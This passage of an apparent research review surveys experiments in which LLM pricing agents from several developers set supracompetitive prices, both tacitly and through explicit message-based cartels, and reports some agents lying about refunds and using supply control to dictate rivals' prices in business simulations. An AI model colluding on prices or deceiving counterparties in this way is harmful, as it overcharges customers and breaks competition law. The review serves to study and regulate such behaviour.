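A firm can ask a language model for every price, but this is expensive. It might instead ask the model occasionally for a set of probabilities and draw its prices from them until the next update. Bichler and colleagues compared these approaches using Gemini 3 Flash in the identical-goods market from their round robin, where prices range from 0.10 (the unit cost) to 0.36.

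| | Agent that posts each price | Agent that updates probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the market | Every price of the last 100 periods, including the rival's | Average results for each of its own prices |
| Output | One price | Probabilities for 21 prices |
| Time between decisions | 1 period | 25 or 50 periods |
| Share of surplus left to customers when two such agents compete | 15% | 95% |

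The wording of the instruction cannot explain this difference, because the agents that updated every 50 periods were given the same wording about profit as those that posted each price. However, the runs with high prices lasted 300 periods, while those with low prices lasted 2,000, so the high prices might eventually have fallen in longer runs.

To find out which differences mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the standard test market and changed one feature at a time, running each change five times. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent had to choose from a grid or produce probabilities. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered the index further, and combining all the changes, including 50 periods between decisions, brought it to 0.13. Results varied widely between runs, so these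 numbers are only a rough guide to the size of each effect.

The agent with less information could still have punished its rival. When products are identical, a seller that suddenly sells nothing knows that someone has undercut it. Waiting 25 periods to respond makes punishment less effective. With two sellers, the delay raises the discount factor needed for collusion from about 0.5 to about 0.97, but a patient firm that changes prices frequently would still exceed that.

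The interface seems instead to change which problem the model tries to solve. A list of both sellers' prices makes it easy to notice that a rival follows price changes, while a table of average profits makes it natural to look for the best entry. Bichler and colleagues could imitate the agent that updates probabilities every 25 periods with a simple rule that gives each price k a score:

$$S_k = v_k - \beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k - \beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k-m)_+$$

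v_k is the recent profit at price k, φ_k measures how often that price has recently failed to sell, and m is the price the agent has used most. The last term penalises each price above m by the number of steps it is above m, and the two β's set the strength of the penalties. The rule turns the scores into probabilities, adds a little upward exploration, and mixes the result with the agent's recent prices.

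The rule contains no description of a rival, yet it predicted the agent's final average price with an average error of 0.020 (one step on the price grid is 0.013). In the fitted version, prices drifted down mainly because the rule rarely tried anything above the current price. The agent therefore resembles the short-sighted learners in Nisan and Zerah's theorem more than a seller that considers how its rival will react.

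Hiding rivals' prices would not always protect customers. In one run, an agent that posted each price competed with an agent that ran the same model but worked from summaries and updated its probabilities every period. When both could see the other's price, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods, almost the maximum. When the agent working from summaries could not see its rival's price, the average was 0.26, still far above the competitive region. That agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were working, and it earned 71% of the profit by mostly pricing below its rival.

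Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices either. When three agents each posted a price every period, they repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices again, ending at an average of 0.26. Four agents settled at the maximum of 0.36. These are also single runs, so they don't show how often each outcome would occur.

A regulator who tested Gemini 3 Flash with one interface could thus conclude that it was safe, while a shop using it with another interface overcharged its customers. The test would have to cover the whole system, including the instructions, the data the model receives and how often it sets a price. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or averaged data. This might help, but a seller could still collect the prices its rivals post publicly.

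### Ways to bring prices down

Garra tested three interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each wording. One added a warning to the prompt that the market was being monitored. Another reduced the profit the agents saw whenever prices stayed above the competitive level:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$$

Here π is the seller's actual profit, X is its accumulated overcharge, and φ is the probability that a regulator detects it, which rises with the average market price. The agents did not know this formula. The remaining intervention added a third seller that drew its prices at random from around 1.47.

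| Intervention | Competitive price | Average price, profit wording | Average price, undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.47 | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Expected damages | 1.47 | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Random third seller | 1.38 | 1.325 | 1.290 |

The warning roughly halved the excess price under the profit wording, but six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive level. Expected damages removed most of the excess. The ranking of the interventions is tentative because there were so few runs, and Garra describes the estimates as exploratory.

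Expected damages, like the regret audit of Hartline and colleagues, require a regulator to know the firms' costs. The third seller had the largest effect, but part of that came from having more competition, and a regulator can't easily add a shop to a market. Prices even fell below the new competitive level, which is good for customers but means that the two firms were giving up profit, so they would have a reason to change their instructions or software.

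### One model advising both sellers

The model never changes in these experiments. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) is a theoretical study of what could happen if two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model and retraining gradually changes its recommendations. A propensity parameter describes how strongly the model leans towards recommending a high price, and an output-fidelity parameter describes how closely its recommendations follow that leaning.

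If fidelity is below a critical threshold, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above the threshold, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and the model's initial leaning determines which one results. With perfect fidelity, the sellers eventually collude fully unless the model's initial leaning is at one of the two extremes.

The hardware stores' game can illustrate why fidelity might matter, though it is much simpler than Cao and Hu's model. Suppose the developer retrains the model to repeat whatever advice earned a store the most. If the two stores receive independent recommendations, a low price earns 2 more than a high one on average, so retraining favours low prices. If they always receive the same recommendation, a high price earns 5 and a low price 3, so retraining favours high prices. If the recommendations have a correlation of ρ, a high price earns 4ρ −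 2 more than a low one on average, so retraining favours high prices when ρ is above one half. A firm that wants consistent answers might reduce the randomness in its model's output, and so raise ρ, without considering its competitor.

Infrequent retraining makes the problem worse in Cao and Hu's model. A developer that waits longer between updates uses a larger batch of data each time, so chance is less likely to push the model from the collusive path to the competitive one. If the model starts on the collusive path, the probability of collusion approaches one as the batch size b grows. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, so a batch four times as large cuts it roughly in half.

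The experiments don't test this mechanism. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' messages out of the model's training data to rule out training as a hidden channel between the sellers. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agents divided the market at three levels of randomness, but they did not retrain the model between runs. How much the theory matters in practice depends on whether developers retrain their models on the results of pricing advice.

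Two stores with the same adviser may not be colluding at all. Suppose a consultant tells every client to charge 1.80, whatever competitors do. Two clients who follow the advice will both charge high prices, but neither is rewarding or punishing the other. A client who ignored the advice and undercut the other would not be punished for it.

The language-model agents differ somewhat from this consultant's clients, because part of their price increase seems to depend on how they respond to each other. In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, but it would have made no difference if the agents recommended high prices regardless of the rival. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents with the profit wording charged less when their rival had the undercutting wording than when it had the profit wording. The rest of the increase may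 come from a shared tendency to recommend high prices.

The sellers' responses to rivals may not amount to punishment, because neither experiment establishes that a seller would have lost money by undercutting. Bichler and colleagues, who avoid the word "collusion", point out that a seller may be able to profit from a brief price cut even when high prices persist. These results count as collusion under Fish and colleagues' broad definition, but not yet under the strict one that Calvano and colleagues prefer. For customers, the distinction matters mainly because it affects the remedy. If a store switched to another developer's model, that might end correlated advice, but it would not necessarily stop two agents from keeping prices high if each had worked out that undercutting leads to a price war.

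## Rival sellers that run different models

Two copies of one language model may set similar prices simply because they are copies. If agents trained by different companies also keep prices high, customers cannot count on competition between software vendors to protect them. Lee tested this by putting models from four developers into one market.

### Four models from four companies

Lee used the four-seller version of the standard test market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran each developer's cheapest model in September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee turned their step-by-step reasoning off or down to the minimum. Lee gave every agent the same short prompt to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning undercutting or coordination. The agents saw the last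 20 periods of prices and could leave themselves two notes of up to 40 words. They could not communicate, and nobody had trained them to play this market together.

Lee tested 11 markets: four with copies of a single model (one market for each model, with four copies in each), six with two copies each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

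| Market | Δ | Average price | Consumer surplus | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Gemini alone | 0.72 | 2.29 | 0.24 | 19 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.86 | 14 |
| GPT alone | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Gemini with Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 0.35 | 20 |
| Gemini with DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.57 | 14 |
| Gemini with GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.46 | 1 |
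| Claude with DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 16 |
| Claude with GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.92 | 3 |
| DeepSeek with GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.96 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 5 |
| *Competitive benchmark* | 0 | 1.33 | 1.02 | |
| *Monopoly benchmark* | 1 | 2.05 | 0.36 | |

Models from different companies can evidently keep prices high the first time they meet. Gemini and Claude earned more than any other combination, and 19 of their 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. Q-learners that met unfamiliar partners, however, kept at most about a quarter of the extra profit they had gained from colluding.

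In the market with all four models, each from a different company, half the runs were supracompetitive, even though the average Δ was 0.02, close to the competitive level. Three runs ended near the monopoly profit and seven more had a Δ between 0.15 and 0.6. The other ten must have averaged about −0.25 or less, so some of them were probably in price wars.

### Low profits at very high prices

GPT's average price was well above the monopoly price, so its Δ of −0.15 does not indicate fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. When all four sellers charge 3.00, about 93% of potential customers buy nothing, so each seller earns less than half the competitive profit. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. According to Lee, the GPT agents' plans contained only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices and no profit calculation, so prices followed whichever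 firm had changed its price last.

Customers in this market did worse on average than they would have under a monopoly, and they did worse still in the runs with prices between 2.8 and 3.2. Consumer surplus in those runs was only 0.01 to 0.04, so nearly all of the 0.29 average in the table comes from the other six runs.

Gemini alone also overshot in some runs. Lee reports that prices stuck at 3.00 in four runs, but also that sellers earned substantially more than the competitive profit in 18 of the 20. These claims can't both be right, because sellers earn less than the competitive profit at 3.00. Probably only two runs stayed at 3.00 and the other two settled somewhat lower.

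### How prices come down and then stop

Most of these markets started above the monopoly price. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly 2.50. The two middle columns of the next table show how often a seller cut its price in the period after a rival newly undercut it.

| Model | Average opening price | Cut in reply, periods 2–30 | Cut in reply, periods 31–200 | Periods with a price change after period 30 |
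|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 63% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 23% | 30% | 23% |

For about 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek usually responded to being undercut by cutting their own prices, and prices fell. Then Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices. A third of the Gemini sellers and 41% of the Claude sellers never changed their price again. Final market prices therefore depended mostly on the prices when they stopped. Gemini started and stopped at higher prices than the others, so Lee calls it an anchor.

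A high opening price is not enough to keep prices high. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but its own market ended 0.40 lower because it kept undercutting.

The opening prices may have come from the numbers in the prompt, which limited prices to between 0 and 5 and gave a unit cost of 1. Claude's 2.50 is the midpoint between the two limits, and Gemini's 3.00 is the midpoint between the cost and the upper limit. Lee did not vary the limits, so a different upper limit might have changed the opening prices and perhaps the final ones too. The short history shown to the agents may also have helped keep prices fixed. Once prices have not changed for 20 periods, an agent sees 20 identical rows and no evidence that another price would earn more.

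The freeze makes it hard to call these outcomes collusion in the strict sense. If three sellers stay at the monopoly price whatever happens, the fourth can earn about 75% more in every remaining period by undercutting them. Gemini and Claude rarely retaliated after period 30, so the risk of punishment was probably not a good reason to forgo this profit. However, Lee did not force any seller to make a large cut, and these figures include undercuts as small as one cent. A larger cut might have provoked a stronger response.

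The agents' notes don't show reliably whether they colluded. Gemini and Claude wrote about cooperation or coordination in about half of all periods, and GPT almost never did. But DeepSeek's agents described their final price as tacit collusion even when it was close to the competitive price.

GPT's main effect on mixed markets was to keep prices from settling. Without GPT, 102 of 120 runs settled, but only 11 of 100 did with it. Two GPT sellers were enough to unsettle a market with Gemini, although markets with only Gemini sellers settled in 19 of 20 runs. GPT moved its price slightly towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals responded to this movement as a signal, so prices kept changing.

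### Does mixing help customers?

Lee expected mixed markets to be less collusive. Across all runs, the average Δ was lower in mixed markets (0.31) than in same-model markets (0.40), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it. Lee made this comparison for Δ, and the last column repeats it for consumer surplus using Lee's figures.

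| Mixed market | Change in Δ | p-value for Δ | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with Claude | +0.16 | 0.035 | −0.01 |
| Gemini with DeepSeek | +0.25 | 0.049 | +0.03 |
| Gemini with GPT | +0.06 | 0.740 | +0.20 |
| Claude with DeepSeek | −0.19 | 0.131 | +0.13 |
| Claude with GPT | −0.36 | 0.091 | +0.52 |
| DeepSeek with GPT | −0.15 | 0.437 | +0.39 |
| All four | −0.38 | 0.017 | +0.51 |

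Δ rose in the pairs that included Gemini and fell in the others, but the results for customers look quite different. Pairing Gemini with Claude raised profits because Gemini's prices fell and Claude's rose, bringing both close to the monopoly level. Customers were about as badly off as they had been, on average, in the two same-model markets.

Customers kept an average surplus of 0.72 in mixed markets and 0.47 in same-model markets. The difference is less encouraging because most of it came from markets with GPT, where competition from other models kept GPT's prices from rising as high as they did in GPT-only markets. In markets without GPT, the averages were 0.58 for mixed markets and 0.53 for same-model ones. Five mixed runs also ended with prices below cost, which no firm would keep up for long.

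The statistical evidence for individual markets is weak. With seven tests, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 even if mixing models has no effect. None of the p-values in the table remains significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests. With a test that compares ranks instead of averages, the drop in the market with all four models is still significant after correction (p = 0.049). The rise for Gemini with Claude should also remain significant on that test, since its uncorrected p-value of 0.003 is even lower. The evidence for differences between same-model markets is stronger. Claude and Gemini each earned significantly more than DeepSeek and GPT after correction.

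Lee collected the runs on two consecutive days, and some results changed between them. Gemini with GPT had a Δ of 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second, and DeepSeek alone went from 0.04 to 0.43. The experiment used one prompt, one market and only the cheapest models, and Lee expects the ranking of models to become outdated quickly. Larger models from the same four companies might well behave differently.

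### Who earns the extra profit

The next table rearranges Lee's results to show how a firm's choice of model affected its Δ. Each entry is the Δ earned by two sellers that ran the row's model against two rivals that ran the column's model.

| Own model | Rivals run Gemini | Rivals run Claude | Rivals run DeepSeek | Rivals run GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
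| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

When two models competed, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Lee finds the same order in the market with all four models, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there (0.16 against 0.12).

Gemini did worse than its partners because it charged slightly more. When paired with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller has a 7% smaller margin but sells 27% more, so it earns about 0.197 per period, compared with 0.167 for a Gemini seller. The gap persisted because Gemini rarely responded when undercut once the market had settled.

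Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm or group keeps its price high and accepts lower sales, while others price just below it and sell more. Lee cites a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which a cartel sets the price and each firm outside it earns more than each member, because outsiders don't have to restrict their output. The leader may still gain, since everyone would earn less without its high price.

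Against rivals running DeepSeek, two sellers earned 0.59 by running Gemini and only 0.24 by running DeepSeek. Gemini was the most profitable choice against every model except itself, and Claude was the most profitable choice against Gemini. If two pairs of firms each chose a model for their own profit, Gemini against Claude would be a stable outcome, because neither pair would gain by switching. Customers would then be about as badly off as under a monopoly. Firms that choose their own models could thus end up with a much more collusive mix than a random one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences between the most profitable choices are small and Lee did not test what happens when a single firm switches.

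### Different goals and different data

Two firms can also give one model different goals or different information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, predict from a simple model that both kinds of difference make collusion harder. Two sellers hold an agreed high price with grim-trigger strategies. This lasts only if both are patient enough, so the less patient seller decides. If a rival detects a price cut only with probability ρ, seller i needs a discount factor of

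$$\delta_i \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

where π^C is the profit at the agreed price, π^D the profit from undercutting it and π^N the competitive profit. For two sellers at the monopoly price in the standard test market, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten.

Keppo and colleagues then ran the two-seller test market with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained for reasoning. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Each combination ran ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

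| Sellers | Price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model against a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger model (32 billion parameters) against a smaller one (14 billion) | 1.78 | 21% |

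Prices fell as the theory predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. A seller with a discount factor of 0 should always undercut, bringing the price down to 1.47, but the price stayed at 1.62. Price leadership can explain the difference. Sellers in the theoretical model can charge only the agreed price or the competitive price, so none can lead at a price in between. In the test market, a seller whose rival always chooses the most profitable immediate response does best by charging about 1.65. In the run that Keppo and colleagues show in detail, the patient agent averaged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. At these prices, both earn more than the competitive profit without needing to threaten each other, and the short-sighted seller earns more than the patient one. This is only one run, but it suggests that a short-sighted rival lowers high prices without bringing them all the way down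 to the competitive level.

The result for unequal data is harder to link to the theory. The agent that could not see its rival's prices could still see its own sales. Demand in this market has no random element, so if the agent's sales fell while its own price stayed the same, its rival must have cut its price. According to the formula, sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 can sustain the monopoly price as long as they notice more than about 3% of cuts. The agent apparently didn't infer its rival's cuts from its own sales, and it settled on 1.60 while its rival charged 1.55.

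Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learners to incompatible algorithms, since a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the Q-learners in this study had first trained with other Q-learners, and high prices mostly disappear even when trained Q-learners are paired with Q-learners they did not train with. The exploration rate in this study also implies only about 250 random prices during training, compared with about 250,000 at the setting Calvano and colleagues used most. Better-trained Q-learners might have sustained higher prices. These two pairs never met the 5% criterion, so the table gives the lower of each pair's two prices in the final period, which understates the average.

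Only the last row pairs two different language models, and the price barely fell, although the sellers took 458 periods to converge instead of 195. Both models come from the DeepSeek family, so the test is much narrower than Lee's. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because it held its price steady early while the smaller one experimented. In the run they show, however, the smaller model charged more throughout and ended at about 1.80, while the larger one charged 1.75. At those prices, the larger model earns about 15% more, so the smaller one bore the cost of leadership.

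A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five per condition, also produced lower prices when the sellers differed. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, a patient and a short-sighted one 2.00, and two agents with unequal data 2.09. Keppo and colleagues take this as support for their main result. But all three averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92, so the lower prices would have raised the sellers' profits as well as helping customers. If both sellers charged these averages, Δ would be about 0.14 for the patient pair, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data.

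### From two sellers to five

In theory, collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues tested this with up to five patient copies of the 32-billion-parameter model. They measured every price rise against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last column corrects for this.

| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported rise | Rise above own competitive price |
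|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers ended exactly at the monopoly price. Four charged about as much above the competitive level as two did, but took 542 periods to converge instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues say that collusion failed to emerge with five sellers because their prices never stayed within 5% of each other. But even the lowest of the five prices in the last period, 1.51, was 15% above the competitive price.

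In this experiment, adding sellers beyond three seems to help customers. The excess over the competitive price, as a share of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, falls from 100% with three sellers to 42% with four and 26% with five. But more sellers don't guarantee low prices. Lee's markets all had four sellers, and the excess was 24% for DeepSeek and 80% for Claude.

### Rivals that choose quantities

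In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also paired models from different developers, using the two-firm, two-product market in which Lin and colleagues had studied market division. They rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised in one product and how unequally the firms shared each product's sales. They compared both measures with the one-period equilibrium. Each average in the table covers 15 runs.

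| Firms | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast alone | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast with GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

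Without rules, pairs of models from different developers averaged 3.22, and same-model pairs averaged 2.98. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that using different models does not reliably disrupt collusion, which is consistent with Lee's overall comparison.

These ratings measure how firms divide the market, not what customers pay, so a high rating doesn't always mean high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the agents in Lin and colleagues' study often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm does this with the product it makes more cheaply, customers can buy 85 units of each product at a price of 57.5. That is below the competitive benchmark, the one-period equilibrium price of about 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,438 per round instead of 1,444. With costs of 40 and 50, this outcome would still receive the highest rating for collusion.

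### Instructions and penalties

The prohibition told the agents not to collude or divide the market but set no penalty, and it barely changed the average rating. Under the enforcement regime, a separate program watched for specialisation and concentrated sales. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and suspended a firm as a last resort. The reasoning is that an expected penalty deters collusion if it exceeds the extra profit from colluding. The share of runs rated severe was 50% without rules, 44.4% under the prohibition and 5.6% under enforcement.

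This is good evidence that agents respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that customers benefited, because the program fined firms for much the same things that the ratings measure. A firm could escape the fines by making more of its costlier product, whether or not prices fell. The agents also read a notice every round with their current status and advice on recovering from a penalty.

An instruction alone greatly reduced prices in an experiment by Keppo and colleagues. When they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the unit cost of 1. But when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prohibited collusion, the same model's collusion rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

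The difference between the two tasks might explain this. A seller that sets prices has an obvious way to avoid any appearance of collusion: charging barely more than its cost. GPT-5-mini also charged about 1.05 when it was merely short-sighted, so pricing this way may be its general approach to competition. A firm that sets quantities has no equally obvious choice. If it competes harder by making more of its cheaper product, the price falls and its rival has less reason to make that product. Both firms then look more specialised, so the collusion rating rises even though customers pay less. Total profit fell by about 4% under the prohibition, but the published averages don't show whether this happened with GPT-5-mini in particular.

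Garra's experiment with DeepSeek falls between the two. A warning in the prompt removed about half of the excess price, and expected damages removed most of it. The damages averaged less than 5% of the agents' gross profit in the later periods, and a keyword search of their plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Agents may respond to penalties without understanding them.

A prompt can also lower prices too far. At a price of 1.04, two sellers earn about 90% less than the competitive profit, so no firm would choose such a prompt voluntarily. A regulator would have to require it and check that firms used it, and Keppo and colleagues consider such checks impractical at present.

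### Why the studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models makes no reliable difference on average, as do Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. These conclusions mostly concern different kinds of variation between sellers. Lee changed the developer but gave every seller the same goal and data. Keppo and colleagues found the largest price drops when they changed the goal, the data or the type of algorithm. When they changed only the language model, by pairing a larger one with a smaller one, the price barely moved.

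The two studies also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare each two-seller variation with a pair of agents that were already close to the monopoly price, so almost any change would lower profits. Lee's comparison includes models that earned little on their own, such as DeepSeek, and a partner like Gemini could raise their profits considerably.

Lee's overall comparison cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Individual mixed markets ranged from a Δ of −0.11 to 0.92, and runs of the same market often ended with quite different results, so the average is little help in predicting what would happen between two particular stores.

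Real competitors would probably differ in several ways at once. One hardware store might run Gemini with a long-term profit goal and a feed of its rival's prices, while the other ran Claude with a quarterly sales target and no such feed. None of the three studies tests all of these differences together. Their results suggest that differences in goals and data would protect customers more than a difference in developer would, though perhaps not completely. Two GPT-5-mini agents with unequal data still charged more than a monopolist would.

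## Experiments in which rival agents can communicate

### What a message channel changes

Sellers who can only watch each other's prices have to find a common high price by trial and error. This can be slow, and it can fail, as it did when GPT agents drifted to prices at which almost nobody bought anything. Sellers who can exchange messages don't need to search. One proposes a price, the others agree, and all of them charge it in the next period, which makes the collusion explicit instead of tacit.

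Messages solve only part of a cartel's problem, however. They help sellers agree on one of many possible high prices, even when firms with different costs prefer different ones. They can also make a threat known before anyone cuts a price, and clear up a misunderstanding before it turns into a price war. But a promise doesn't change the profit a seller would earn at any given set of prices. A seller that has promised to charge the monopoly price can still gain by undercutting the others, and it has to value future profits just as highly to keep that price as it would without messages.

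### Agreeing on a price

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, one warned the others in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

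Anthropic reports that the agents also colluded when they had no direct channel, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This is much weaker evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed fiercely. That competitive price would be close to the wholesale price of 10, but Anthropic does not report what price the agents settled on, how many games it ran or how much the sellers earned.

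Every agent in the game was a Claude model, and copies of one model often make the same choice without discussing it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. This similarity doesn't always help them cooperate. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, losing much of their reward. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, partly because they will have different histories and presumably "won't all be Claudes".

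*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* covers models from several developers. Three language models acted as buyers and three as sellers in an auction that ran for eight rounds. The price of each trade was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. If a buyer bid 93, for example, a seller who asked 70 instead of 50 raised the price from 71.50 to 81.50, but risked losing the trade to a seller who asked less. The agents also had a chat channel, which the prompt compared to WhatsApp. The prompt explained how to send messages and that agents could stay silent, but didn't suggest what to write.

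Many of the sellers used the channel to propose minimum prices or to take turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 then read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of games with a score of at least 7.

| Developer | Share of games, by model |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30%; Grok 3: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71%; V3: 26% |
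| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51%; GPT-4o: 23% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B: 57% |
| Mistral | Medium 3: 47% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 36%; Claude Sonnet 4: 32% |

The models are all from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The scores also need caution because o3 was both the judge and one of the players, and may have judged its own messages differently from those of other models. A bigger problem is what o3 counted as illegal. A DeepSeek V3 agent received a 9 for arranging trades with a buyer below the rival sellers' price floors, which is closer to breaking a cartel than to running one. A DeepSeek R1 agent received a 10 in a game where it proposed, among other things, a minimum price of 66 when its cost was 65. The agent was clearly trying to stop others from undercutting, but buyers would hardly have noticed the difference.

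The scores therefore measure what agents wrote, and only loosely what buyers paid. Still, the quoted messages are hard to interpret as anything but explicit attempts to collude, because sellers repeatedly asked one another to keep prices up and not to undercut.

### Agreements between models from different developers

The published records suggest that some of these cartels included models from different developers. The same game number appears under both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in that game each model proposed asking prices for all three sellers. Two other games also appear under models from two developers.

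Clearer evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

In one Arena competition in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 faced Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Opus 4.6 proposed that everyone charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the business magazine Inc. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself: "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' later post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists price cartels among the practices the company had seen in Opus 4.6 and two of its successors, along with lying about refunds and using control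 over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Andon Labs has since run several more competitions, each with models from at least two developers.

| Month (2026) | Competitors | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
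| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

In June, the only agreements were between two Claude models. In July, models from different companies made agreements, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first one. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but not which model was behind each human pseudonym. Recognising a copy of themselves therefore can't be why they agreed.

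With so few games, it is hard to say how much the models differ. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from the company's other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. The number of emails doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the share of them about coordination was also more than twice as high.

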